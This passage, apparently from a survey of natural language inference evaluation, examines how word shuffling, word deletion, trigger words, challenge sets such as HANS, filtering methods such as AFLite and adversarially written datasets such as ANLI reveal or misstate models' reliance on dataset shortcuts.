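Other tasks do. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks and shuffled one sentence of each example the models had got right. The test sets had two equally common labels, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues measured sensitivity to word order as:

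sensitivity = (100 − accuracy after shuffling) / (100 − 50)

Accuracy fell to 50.7 per cent (a sensitivity of 0.99) when the task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but only to 75.7 per cent (a sensitivity of 0.49) on RTE, a small NLI dataset.

Models can also learn to reject shuffled text in NLI. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained RoBERTa on damaged MNLI pairs. The model then recognised 97.1 per cent of new damaged pairs, while its accuracy on intact pairs fell by about two points. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that models trained in a similar way also recognised shuffled pairs from ANLI, a dataset they had not seen in training. The original models could therefore detect word order, but were insensitive to it because their training didn't require them to use it.

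Pham and colleagues also swapped just two nouns in a sentence, which usually keeps it grammatical but often changes its meaning. On RTE, the models still gave the original label in 85.9 per cent of cases. This figure does not separate swaps that change the correct label from swaps that do not. Swapping the names in "Anna met Ben" leaves the meaning the same, but swapping them in "Anna paid Ben" changes who paid whom.

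### How people do on the damaged pairs

Readers can sometimes still understand a sentence after its words are shuffled. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis becomes "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and most people could guess that boats are near bars and restaurants. A model's score on shuffled text is therefore hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

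Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to mentally reconstruct 450 damaged pairs and label them. The workers chose the correct label 35 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for intact pairs. Only some of the damaged pairs had reordered words; others had words removed or replaced, and some had a one-word hypothesis. RoBERTa averaged 71.7 per cent across all nine kinds of damage. The gap between RoBERTa and the workers is large enough to suggest a real difference, but their scores aren't quite comparable, because RoBERTa's mostly measures how often it repeated its original answer, right or wrong.

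Sinha and colleagues gave two NLI experts 200 shuffled pairs, all of which RoBERTa had labelled correctly. One expert labelled 58.1 per cent correctly and the other 37.8 per cent. The researchers concluded that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa, but the way they chose the pairs guaranteed RoBERTa a score of 100 per cent.

The averages allow a fairer comparison. RoBERTa had labelled half of the original pairs correctly, so on typical shuffled versions of them it would score midway between 70.7 and 38.3 per cent, or about 54.5, which is below one expert and above the other. The comparison is still rough, because the shuffled versions that RoBERTa labelled correctly may also have been easier for people. With only two experts, whose scores differed by 20 points, the study doesn't establish that people are worse than the model at reading shuffled pairs.

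### Deleted words

Deleting every word of one class, such as all nouns, shows which words a model's answers depend on. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on normal MNLI data and tested it on sentence pairs from MNLI's matched development set with a word class deleted.

| Words removed from the test pairs | Number removed | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
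|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.7 | – |
| Conjunctions | 9,458 | 82.8 | 1.0 |
| Determiners | 32,921 | 79.3 | 4.4 |
| Adjectives | 23,724 | 74.6 | 9.1 |
| Verbs | 57,914 | 74.0 | 9.8 |
| Adverbs | 17,639 | 72.4 | 11.3 |
| Nouns | 81,882 | 69.8 | 13.9 |
| All except nouns and verbs | 183,498 | 52.9 | 30.8 |

BERT still labelled 69.8 per cent of the pairs correctly with all nouns removed from both sentences. It did much worse when given only the nouns and verbs, although a reader might expect those words to carry most of the meaning.

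The results for adverbs suggest that a model may look robust because it relies on a few cue words. Removing the adverbs lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the nouns, although there were less than a quarter as many adverbs. Part-of-speech taggers usually count *not* and *never* as adverbs, and these words are strong cues to contradiction in MNLI. They are also essential to the meaning of many sentences, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether BERT used them as cues or as part of an inference.

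Some pairs still contain enough information for a partial inference after their nouns are removed. For example, BERT correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction. That label is reasonable because "not all" still conflicts with "every single".

Models may also fill in some of the missing words. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) tested this on a paraphrase dataset by asking RoBERTa to predict one missing noun in each sentence. It was right 34.1 per cent of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7 per cent when the other nouns were missing too. Filling in missing words could therefore explain some of the correct answers on noun-free text, but probably not most of them.

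The effect of deletion depends on the dataset. In the 2022 experiments by Talman and colleagues, removing nouns from the test pairs lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.9 to 72.9 per cent on MNLI and from 70.0 to 53.8 per cent on RTE. Always answering "not entailed" on RTE would score 52.7 per cent, only 1.1 points below RoBERTa's accuracy without nouns.

They also reported that a model trained without nouns scored 47.3 per cent on intact RTE pairs, which is exactly the share of entailments in the test data (131 out of 277). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that the model had probably given every pair the same label. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, the average score was 62.9 per cent. A sharp fall in accuracy can thus come from a failed training run, even if the model could have used the remaining words.

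In the 2021 experiments, altering the input lowered scores more on ANLI than on MNLI. A large RoBERTa model trained on ANLI and other NLI data scored 73.8 per cent on ANLI's first round, but 43.7 per cent without nouns and 35.5 per cent with the words shuffled. Talman and colleagues took this as evidence that ANLI has fewer cues and is a better test of understanding. The 2026 repetition with large language models found the same contrast between the datasets.

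Fewer cues may be only part of the explanation, because the ANLI test also removed more words. ANLI's premises are much longer than MNLI's, and removing the nouns took about 28 words from each first-round pair, compared with about eight from each MNLI pair. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 study measured how well people could label the remaining text.

### Why contradictions resist trigger words

Adding a single word can also expose a shortcut, and the effect differs greatly between labels. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a compact encoder, on SNLI. They used ESIM to search for words that caused errors when placed before the hypothesis. These included *nobody* and *no* for entailments, *cats* and *cat* for neutral pairs, and *joyously* and *celebrating* for contradictions. As a control, they added random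 words from SNLI.

| Correct label | No added word (%) | Random word (%) | Trigger word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2 | 71.2 | 25.8 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.0 | 25.8 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 |

Cues explain the errors on neutral pairs well. In SNLI, 96 per cent of occurrences of *cats* are in contradictions, and ELECTRA labelled 73.6 per cent of the neutral pairs as contradictions after the attack. Mentioning cats before a sentence about someone kicking a ball is no good reason to change the label from neutral to contradiction.

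Verma and Agarwal argue that contradictions resisted the added words because they already contain more giveaway words, which the additions can't remove. The five words most closely linked to contradiction occurred 312 times in total, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

This explanation is plausible but can't account for the whole difference. The five strongest contradiction words that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2 per cent of contradictions, so together they cover at most 16 per cent. If those words protected every contradiction containing them, and the attack worked as well on the rest as it did on entailments, accuracy on contradictions would have fallen to about 37 per cent. To keep it at 83.6 per cent, giveaway words would have had to protect nearly nine contradictions in ten. Weaker cues might provide some of that protection, but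 Verma and Agarwal did not compare contradictions with and without cues.

The meaning of the labels offers another explanation. An entailed hypothesis must follow in full from the premise, so almost any addition can undermine it. Random words lowered accuracy on entailments by 19 points, and most of the wrong predictions were "neutral", which may sometimes be a sensible reading of the altered sentence. But if a hypothesis already conflicts with its premise, adding *joyously* doesn't remove the conflict. Even a model that understood the sentences might therefore classify altered contradictions more accurately than altered entailments.

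The attack on contradictions may also have been weaker. In SNLI, *joyously* appears only in neutral pairs, but it may be too rare for the model to have learned that association. A fair comparison would use trigger words that are equally common and equally predictive, and people would check whether each altered pair keeps its label.

### What a robustness score needs

In their 2021 paper, Talman and colleagues recommended four checks for any new NLI dataset: running a hypothesis-only baseline, shuffling words, deleting word classes, and swapping the premise and hypothesis. The swap can show whether a model changes its answer when it should. For example, if the premise mentions a footbridge and the hypothesis mentions only a bridge, swapping them turns an entailment into a neutral pair.

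That example also shows that a neutral pair can change label when its premise and hypothesis are exchanged, which the usual scoring of this check assumes won't happen. With the bridge as the premise, the pair is neutral, and the exchange turns it into an entailment. People therefore have to relabel the exchanged pairs before scoring them.

A score on altered input can be evidence of robustness only if the test includes enough pairs whose correct label changes with the alteration. The tester should report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged labels, because the average depends on how many of each the test contains.

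Testers also need to separate the examples whose surviving cues point to the right label from those whose cues do not. In a test with swapped opposites, they could choose equal numbers of word pairs that usually went with each label in training, so that contradiction does not dominate. A model that had learned how opposites work should do about equally well on each group of pairs.

Researchers should choose altered pairs without looking at the model's answers, and have people label the same pairs. If people agree on a label, the pair still tests inference. If they can only guess, a model that does much better must be using something they can't, such as cues, memorised examples or a better guess at the missing words.

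## What test sets built against the cues measure

A tester can also use a challenge set instead of altering existing pairs. The best-known challenge set in NLI is HANS. If a model fails pairs where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, but passes similar pairs where it gives the right one, the model is probably using that shortcut. But HANS scores are easy to misread, because a model can do better on the misleading pairs just by answering "entailment" less often.

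### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around three rules, which they call heuristics, that they expected models to learn from MNLI:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
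- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the overlap rule. To keep the groups separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no hypothesis in one group also fitted a narrower rule.

The researchers wrote ten templates for each rule, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 15,000 entailed pairs and 15,000 non-entailed ones. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly, so a model can't reject a hypothesis as absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Some templates also depend on which constructions a verb can appear in. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The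 doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from training data that never had "believed" followed by a clause. They therefore chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each relevant construction.

HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label because many of its non-entailed pairs could be either. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. Merging the labels after the model has answered could be unfair to a model that gives entailment a probability of 0.4 and the other labels 0.3 each, since its answer would count as entailment. McCoy and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction, but this made little difference because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. Merging the labels before training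 also made little difference.

In the original 2019 experiment, BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI. On HANS, it averaged 98 per cent on the entailed templates and 12 per cent on the non-entailed ones. Its average on the non-entailed templates was about 16 per cent for the overlap rule, 4 per cent for subsequence and 16 per cent for constituent.

Crowd workers find HANS difficult too, but unlike the models, they do not favour either label. They scored 76 per cent, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions. Their accuracy was 75 per cent on entailed pairs and 77 per cent on non-entailed ones. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

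### Why the overall score misleads

A model that follows the overlap rule on every pair in HANS always answers "entailment" and scores 50 per cent. A model that guesses gets the same score, so the overall score can't be used to tell them apart.

The 2026 experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava show how much this matters. Over three runs, an ordinary BERT model averaged 52.4 per cent overall, but only 9.5 per cent on the non-entailed overlap pairs, 1.4 on the subsequence pairs and 5.3 on the constituent pairs. HANS has equally many pairs in each group, so these figures also determine the accuracy on entailed pairs:

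average on non-entailed pairs = (9.53 + 1.44 + 5.33) / 3 = 5.43

accuracy on entailed pairs = 2 × 52.41 − 5.43 = 99.4

The model therefore got nearly every entailed pair right and nearly every non-entailed pair wrong. RoBERTa scored 74.5 per cent overall, but its results also varied widely by type of pair. It scored about 98.5 per cent on entailed pairs. On non-entailed pairs, it scored 80.5 per cent for overlap, 40.7 for constituent and 30.2 for subsequence.

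### Answering "non-entailment" more often

Because of this imbalance, researchers often treat the scores on non-entailed pairs as the evidence of robustness. But those scores rise whenever a model answers "non-entailment" more often, whatever its reason. Suppose we take Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model and change some of its "entailment" answers to "non-entailment", chosen at random:

| "Entailment" answers changed (%) | Overlap, non-entailed (%) | Subsequence, non-entailed (%) | Constituent, non-entailed (%) | All entailed pairs (%) | Overall (%) |
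|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 99.4 | 52.4 |
| 25 | 32.1 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 54.8 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |

Replacing each "entailment" answer with a coin flip would raise all three non-entailed scores above 50 per cent. The overall score would barely change, which would show that the gains did not come from better inference.

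A non-random shift can also raise the overall score. Suppose a model gives every entailed pair an entailment probability of 0.9 and every non-entailed pair 0.7. It answers "entailment" every time and scores 50 per cent. If all these probabilities fall by 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4, the model scores 100 per cent. It could already tell the two kinds of pair apart, so it has learned nothing new about the sentences. Researchers can check for this by calculating how often a randomly chosen entailed pair has a higher entailment probability than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. Lowering every probability by the same amount does not change that figure.

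In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's results, most of the apparent gain was made by sacrificing accuracy on entailed pairs. They applied LEACE, a method for erasing chosen information from a model's internal representations, to RoBERTa. Its non-entailed scores rose to 94.9 per cent for overlap, 59.3 for subsequence and 63.1 for constituent, but its overall score fell from 74.5 to 71.6. Accuracy on entailed pairs must have fallen from 98.5 to about 71 per cent, and Ravuru and Srivastava report an even lower figure of 59.

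HANS also allows a more detailed check, because several constructions occur in both entailed and non-entailed pairs. The table uses the original BERT results to compare how often the model answered "entailment" when that was right and when it was wrong.

| Construction | "Entailment" when right (%) | "Entailment" when wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause after a word like "because" or "unless" | 100 | 50 | 50 |
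| Prepositional phrase | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Clause after a verb like "remembered" or "said" | 99 | 78 | 21 |
| Relative clause | 99 | 82 | 17 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 77 | 61 | 16 |
| Adverb like "certainly" or "probably" | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Passive verb | 100 | 100 | 0 |

BERT correctly rejected 39 per cent of the non-entailed pairs with nouns joined by "and", its best result on the overlap rule. But it also wrongly rejected 23 per cent of the entailed pairs of this kind, so much of the 39 per cent may reflect a general tendency to reject such sentences. The difference in the last column is a better measure, because changing answers at random can only shrink it. It is still approximate, since the entailed and non-entailed templates differ in other ways.

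One experiment in *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) uses more closely matched examples. It pairs premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs" with both "The girl laughs" and "The dog laughs". The two hypotheses overlap equally with the premise, but only the first follows from it. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 65.5 per cent on 200 such pairs. Without separate scores for the two labels, we can't tell whether it was right about two-thirds of the time on each, or accepted every entailed hypothesis and wrongly accepted nearly 70 per cent of the others.

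### The opposite error at low overlap

Every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so HANS can't show how models handle pairs with few shared words. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested this by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and grouping all of SNLI's pairs by word overlap. They averaged their results over three runs.

| Hypothesis words also in the premise | BERT, entailed (%) | BERT, non-entailed (%) | RoBERTa, entailed (%) | RoBERTa, non-entailed (%) |
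|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The top row supports the main finding from HANS. The models also accepted most of the misleading hypotheses when people had written the sentences, so odd templates can't fully explain the errors. But the problem was much smaller when overlap was just below full. BERT rejected 83 per cent of the non-entailed hypotheses there, so a HANS score only describes behaviour at full overlap.

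When the premise and hypothesis shared few words, the models made the opposite error and rejected many hypotheses that did follow. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. In one entailed pair with no shared words, the premise is "A couple sits in the grass" and the hypothesis is "People are outside".

The reverse bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between entailed and non-entailed pairs. Recognising an entailment with no shared words takes knowledge about couples, grass and the outdoors, while a hypothesis about an unrelated event is easy to reject. Joshi and colleagues' experiments also suggested that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. Merging neutral and contradiction into one non-entailed label adds to the gap, because random guessing among the three original labels is right on two-thirds of the non-entailed pairs but only a third of the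 entailed ones.

Even so, these pairs usefully complement HANS, because a model that merely answers "non-entailment" more often will do better on HANS's misleading pairs and worse on low-overlap entailments. Rajaee and colleagues tried three debiasing methods, which helped with fully overlapping non-entailments but not with low-overlap entailments. They also tested BERT before fine-tuning by turning NLI pairs into fill-in-the-blank questions. It showed no preference for either label, but a few training examples were enough to produce a bias towards entailment.

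### Replaced words and added phrases

Other researchers build test sets from existing sentences. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made hypotheses by replacing a word in an SNLI premise. For example, replacing "saxophone" with "trumpet" in a premise about a man playing a saxophone produces a hypothesis that contradicts it.

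This design keeps the grammar simple and makes the answer depend on what the words mean, but it also gives almost every pair very high overlap. If a model answers "entailment" for the saxophone and the trumpet, it may not have learned that they are different instruments, or it may have learned this but follow the overlap rule anyway. Most of the pairs are contradictions, so a model biased towards that label has an advantage. As with Sanchez Carmona and colleagues' swapped opposites, a model could also get a pair right by using the label the two words usually had in training.

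*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) added text that leaves the correct label unchanged. Its overlap test, as McCoy and colleagues describe it, adds "and true is true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses. If all seven words of a hypothesis appear in the premise and none of the added words do, its overlap falls from 100 to 64 per cent.

Besides lowering overlap, the addition makes the hypothesis very odd and four words longer, and length is itself a cue to the neutral label. Any of these changes could cause a model to switch its answer from "entailment" to "neutral". To separate these effects, a tester could compare several additions of the same length, some of which reuse words from the premise.

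Unlike HANS, this test alters ordinary MNLI sentences, so it covers a wider range of language. But the added phrase never changes the correct label, so a model that has learned to ignore the phrase will do well even if it still uses overlap elsewhere.

### SNLI's hard subset

Testers can also select difficult pairs from an existing test set instead of writing new ones. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into an "easy" subset of pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and a "hard" subset of pairs that it labelled incorrectly.

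The hard subset consists of pairs that a classifier mislabels, so cues in the hypothesis tend to point to the wrong label. The subset is nevertheless often treated as free of these cues. The classifier used to select it would score zero on it, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing. Scores can therefore understate robustness on the hard subset and overstate it on the easy one. ANLI has a similar problem because it also selects pairs by a model's errors.

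Ignatev and colleagues found signs of this in 2025. They replaced every premise in 276 easy pairs and 285 hard ones with "Something is happening." A fine-tuned RoBERTa still gave the original label to 51.4 per cent of the easy pairs, but to only 28.1 per cent of the hard ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. Since every pair now had the same premise, its answers depended on the hypothesis.

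With the real premises, RoBERTa scored 98.9 per cent on the easy pairs and 83.1 per cent on the hard ones. Misleading cues may explain part of the drop, but the hard pairs may also be harder to judge or have less accurate labels. A mislabelled hypothesis will often look typical of a different label, so it is likely to end up in the hard subset. GPT-4o, which was prompted without being fine-tuned on NLI for this test, also dropped, from 96.3 to 85.6 per cent. Ambiguity or labelling errors are therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though GPT-4o could have learned the same cues in its earlier training.

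Removing one cue may also have strengthened another. Ignatev and colleagues measured overlap with BLEU, a score based on the words and short phrases that two sentences share. For each premise, they labelled the most similar hypothesis "entailment", the least similar "contradiction" and the remaining one "neutral". This method scored 39.1 per cent on the easy pairs and 44.6 on the hard ones. They concluded that an overlap shortcut may work better on the hard subset.

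The evidence for that is suggestive at best. With samples this small, the difference between two such scores typically varies by about 4 points by chance, so a gap of 5.5 points is not surprising. But the concern is reasonable, because a classifier that isn't given the premise can't select against overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. A larger test would be easy to run, since SNLI's full test set is available.

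### A gap in the data or a limit of the model

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data contained too few relevant examples, or because it can't learn what the test requires. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a challenge set used only for evaluation shows what a model learned from its training data. To find out what the model could learn, researchers also need to train it on similar examples.

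Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) built a diagnostic method on this idea in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took a trained model, fine-tuned it on a small number of examples from the challenge set, and tested it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. There are three main outcomes:

- If the challenge score rises to about the level of the original score, and the original score holds, the training data probably lacked such examples.
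- If the challenge score stays low, the model may be unable to learn the task from examples like these.
- If the original score falls, the challenge examples may conflict with the original data, for instance because they contain cues of their own.

With this method, some of Naik and colleagues' stress tests were no longer difficult after models had seen a small number of examples from them, while others remained difficult.

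McCoy and colleagues had tried something similar with HANS, using much more data. They added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8 per cent, and retrained each model from scratch. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. DAM's MNLI score fell from 72.4 to 66.0 per cent. It also still failed wherever the answer depended on word order, which DAM ignores, so the method correctly identified a known limit of the model.

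A rise in the challenge score after training on added examples may mean that the model has learned the templates rather than the inference. McCoy and colleagues checked this by leaving some templates out of the added data and testing on those. In one trial, they left out the templates with a clause after a word like "because" or "unless". BERT still correctly rejected every pair of the type "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", up from half before the extra training.

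But BERT now accepted only 3 per cent of the matching entailed pairs, such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", down from 100 per cent. It had answered "entailment" 50 points more often when that was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was now 3 points. The extra training had taught BERT to reject nearly all such hypotheses, whether or not the premise entailed them.

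Other templates gave better results. BERT transferred what it had learned to new sentences with "certainly" and "probably", whether or not the hypothesis followed. It also improved on another dataset that uses comparisons, which HANS lacks, although the gain was much larger for short sentences than for long ones. Inoculation can therefore show that a model can learn the examples it has seen, but researchers need held-out constructions with both labels to find out what it learned.

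### Can an ordinary new dataset reveal shortcuts?

Each of these tests targets a shortcut that someone already suspected. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, suggest that studying a model's internal workings might one day reveal shortcuts without such guesses, but argue that current methods are too inconsistent. Many researchers instead use an out-of-distribution test, which runs the model on an existing dataset from another source. They assume that a model using shortcuts will do badly there.

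Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested that assumption in question answering, not NLI. Their models had been trained on the SQuAD dataset to find the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts. To measure reliance, they compared accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut could solve with accuracy on questions it could not.

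They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table also shows how much a RoBERTa model trained on each dataset relies on shortcuts on average, measured as the relative fall in accuracy when the shortcuts don't work.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Fall in accuracy after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
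| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

A τ of 0.09 means that NaturalQuestions and the shortcut measure ordered only about 55 per cent of model pairs the same way, hardly better than chance. SQuAD's validation questions matched the shortcut measure's ordering far more closely, although the comparison may favour them because the researchers also used them to measure the shortcuts. The best model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could be one that depended on shortcuts 23 per cent more than the most robust model.

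One reason is that different datasets can share the same shortcuts, so a model that learned them from one dataset can still benefit from them on another. This can't be the only reason, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on the shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for detecting them.

Štefánik and colleagues did not test NLI, partly because they found only three documented shortcuts for it. But similar problems are likely, since SNLI and MNLI were built by much the same method and share many cues. The BERT model that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MNLI did nearly as well on SNLI (80.1 per cent) as on MNLI (84.6 per cent), but it rejected only about 5 per cent of HANS's misleading hypotheses. Testing on SNLI could hardly have revealed this weakness, because so few of its non-entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise.

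## Repairing the data

Researchers have tried to remove the cues from NLI datasets by deleting pairs, paying people to write harder ones, editing pairs so that the label changes, and generating new pairs with a language model. They can use the resulting data to train or test models, but data that make a model more robust do not always measure robustness well.

### Deleting the predictable pairs

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes pairs whose labels a simple classifier can predict. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which used it on commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to NLI. Nobody has to name the cues in advance. On SNLI, the procedure is:

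1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training pairs and set those pairs aside.
2. Use this model to turn every other pair into a list of numbers, called its representation.
3. Split the pairs at random, train a linear classifier on the representations in one part, and let it predict the labels in the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
4. Give each pair a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
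5. Delete the pairs with the highest scores, as long as those scores reach a set threshold, and go back to step 3. Stop when too few pairs reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a paper on the order of events in time, used a simpler version with 20 classifiers and a cut-off of 0.8. If 12 of them make a prediction for an item and 10 are right, the item scores 0.83 and is removed. If only 9 are right, it scores 0.75 and is kept.

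The aim is to find the subset of a given minimum size on which these classifiers do worst. There are far too many subsets to check, but the classifiers' expected accuracy on a subset is simply the average of its pairs' predictability scores:

expected accuracy = (sum of predictability scores) / (number of pairs)

Deleting the highest-scoring pairs is therefore a sensible approximation. The scores have to be recalculated after each round of deletions, because classifiers trained on the remaining pairs may find other cues. When Le Bras and colleagues made all the deletions at once with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1 per cent on the remaining pairs, compared with 62.6 per cent after the full procedure.

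The table shows accuracy on SNLI's development set before and after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the data three times, each time with representations from a different model.

| Data | RoBERTa (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa, hypothesis only (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.6 | 91.3 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random training subset of 92,000 pairs | 88.3 | 87.6 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
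| Filtered with ESIM | 78.9 | 74.7 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Filtered with BERT | 71.4 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 62.6 | 57.0 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set accounts for only a few points of the drop. Filtering with RoBERTa also removed much of the information about the label that the hypotheses contained, although the hypothesis-only score of 48.5 per cent is still 15 points above random guessing.

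The main objection is that a pair can be predictable without containing a cue. The RoBERTa model that supplies the representations has already learned the task from both sentences, so a linear classifier may succeed because the representation contains the result of a correct inference. For example, any competent model should correctly label "There are animals outdoors" as following from a caption about dogs in a field, so AFLite would probably delete that pair. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuinely easy pairs. The 10-point fall in the human score is consistent with this, though it may also reflect a larger share of ambiguous pairs in the remaining data.

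They also tested the method on artificial data, where they knew which features were spurious. They arranged points in rings, so that no straight line could separate the classes, and gave three-quarters of the points an extra feature that revealed the class. AFLite removed most of the points with the extra feature, and the task became hard again for a linear classifier but not for a more flexible one. The planted feature was the only one that was easy to use in that experiment, whereas SNLI also contains correct inferences that are easy, and AFLite could remove those too.

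Filtering also disadvantages the model used as the filter. RoBERTa trails people by 3.4 points on the data filtered with ESIM and by 15.2 on the data filtered with RoBERTa. The second gap is wider partly because RoBERTa is a stronger filter, which lowers every score. But between the last two rows of the table, RoBERTa's score falls by 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and the human score by 2.5. The score of 62.6 per cent therefore probably understates RoBERTa's ability, much as SNLI's hard subset does.

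As training data, the filtered pairs helped mainly on HANS. Le Bras and colleagues used a looser threshold that left 182,000 pairs.

| RoBERTa trained on | HANS overlap, non-entailed (%) | Subsequence, non-entailed (%) | Constituent, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 filtered pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

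These scores cover only pairs where "non-entailment" is the right answer, so some of the gain could come from a general shift towards that answer. On seven other categories of difficult NLI pairs, the model trained on the filtered third of SNLI scored between 2.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the one trained on the full dataset, which is still a good result with so much less data.

### Writing pairs that fool a model

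Nie and colleagues paid people to write new hard pairs for ANLI instead of searching old data for them. A worker saw a short passage and a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The target model then labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained why the model might have failed, and two other people checked the label. A third settled any disagreement.

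The training set, unlike the development and test sets, also includes attempts that failed to fool the model. Some workers wrote only for the test set, so that a model could not benefit from learning their style during training.

The target in round 1 was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. In rounds 2 and 3 it was a group of RoBERTa models, also trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and on the ANLI data collected by then. Fooling the target became harder. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3 per cent in round 1 to 8.1 per cent in round 2, and the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

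A test made of one model's errors is unfair to that model. Suppose two models each mislabel 20 of 100 pairs, with 10 errors in common. On a test made of the first model's 20 errors, the first model scores zero and the second scores 50 per cent, although they were equally accurate on the full set. ANLI's scores show the same effect.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
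|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

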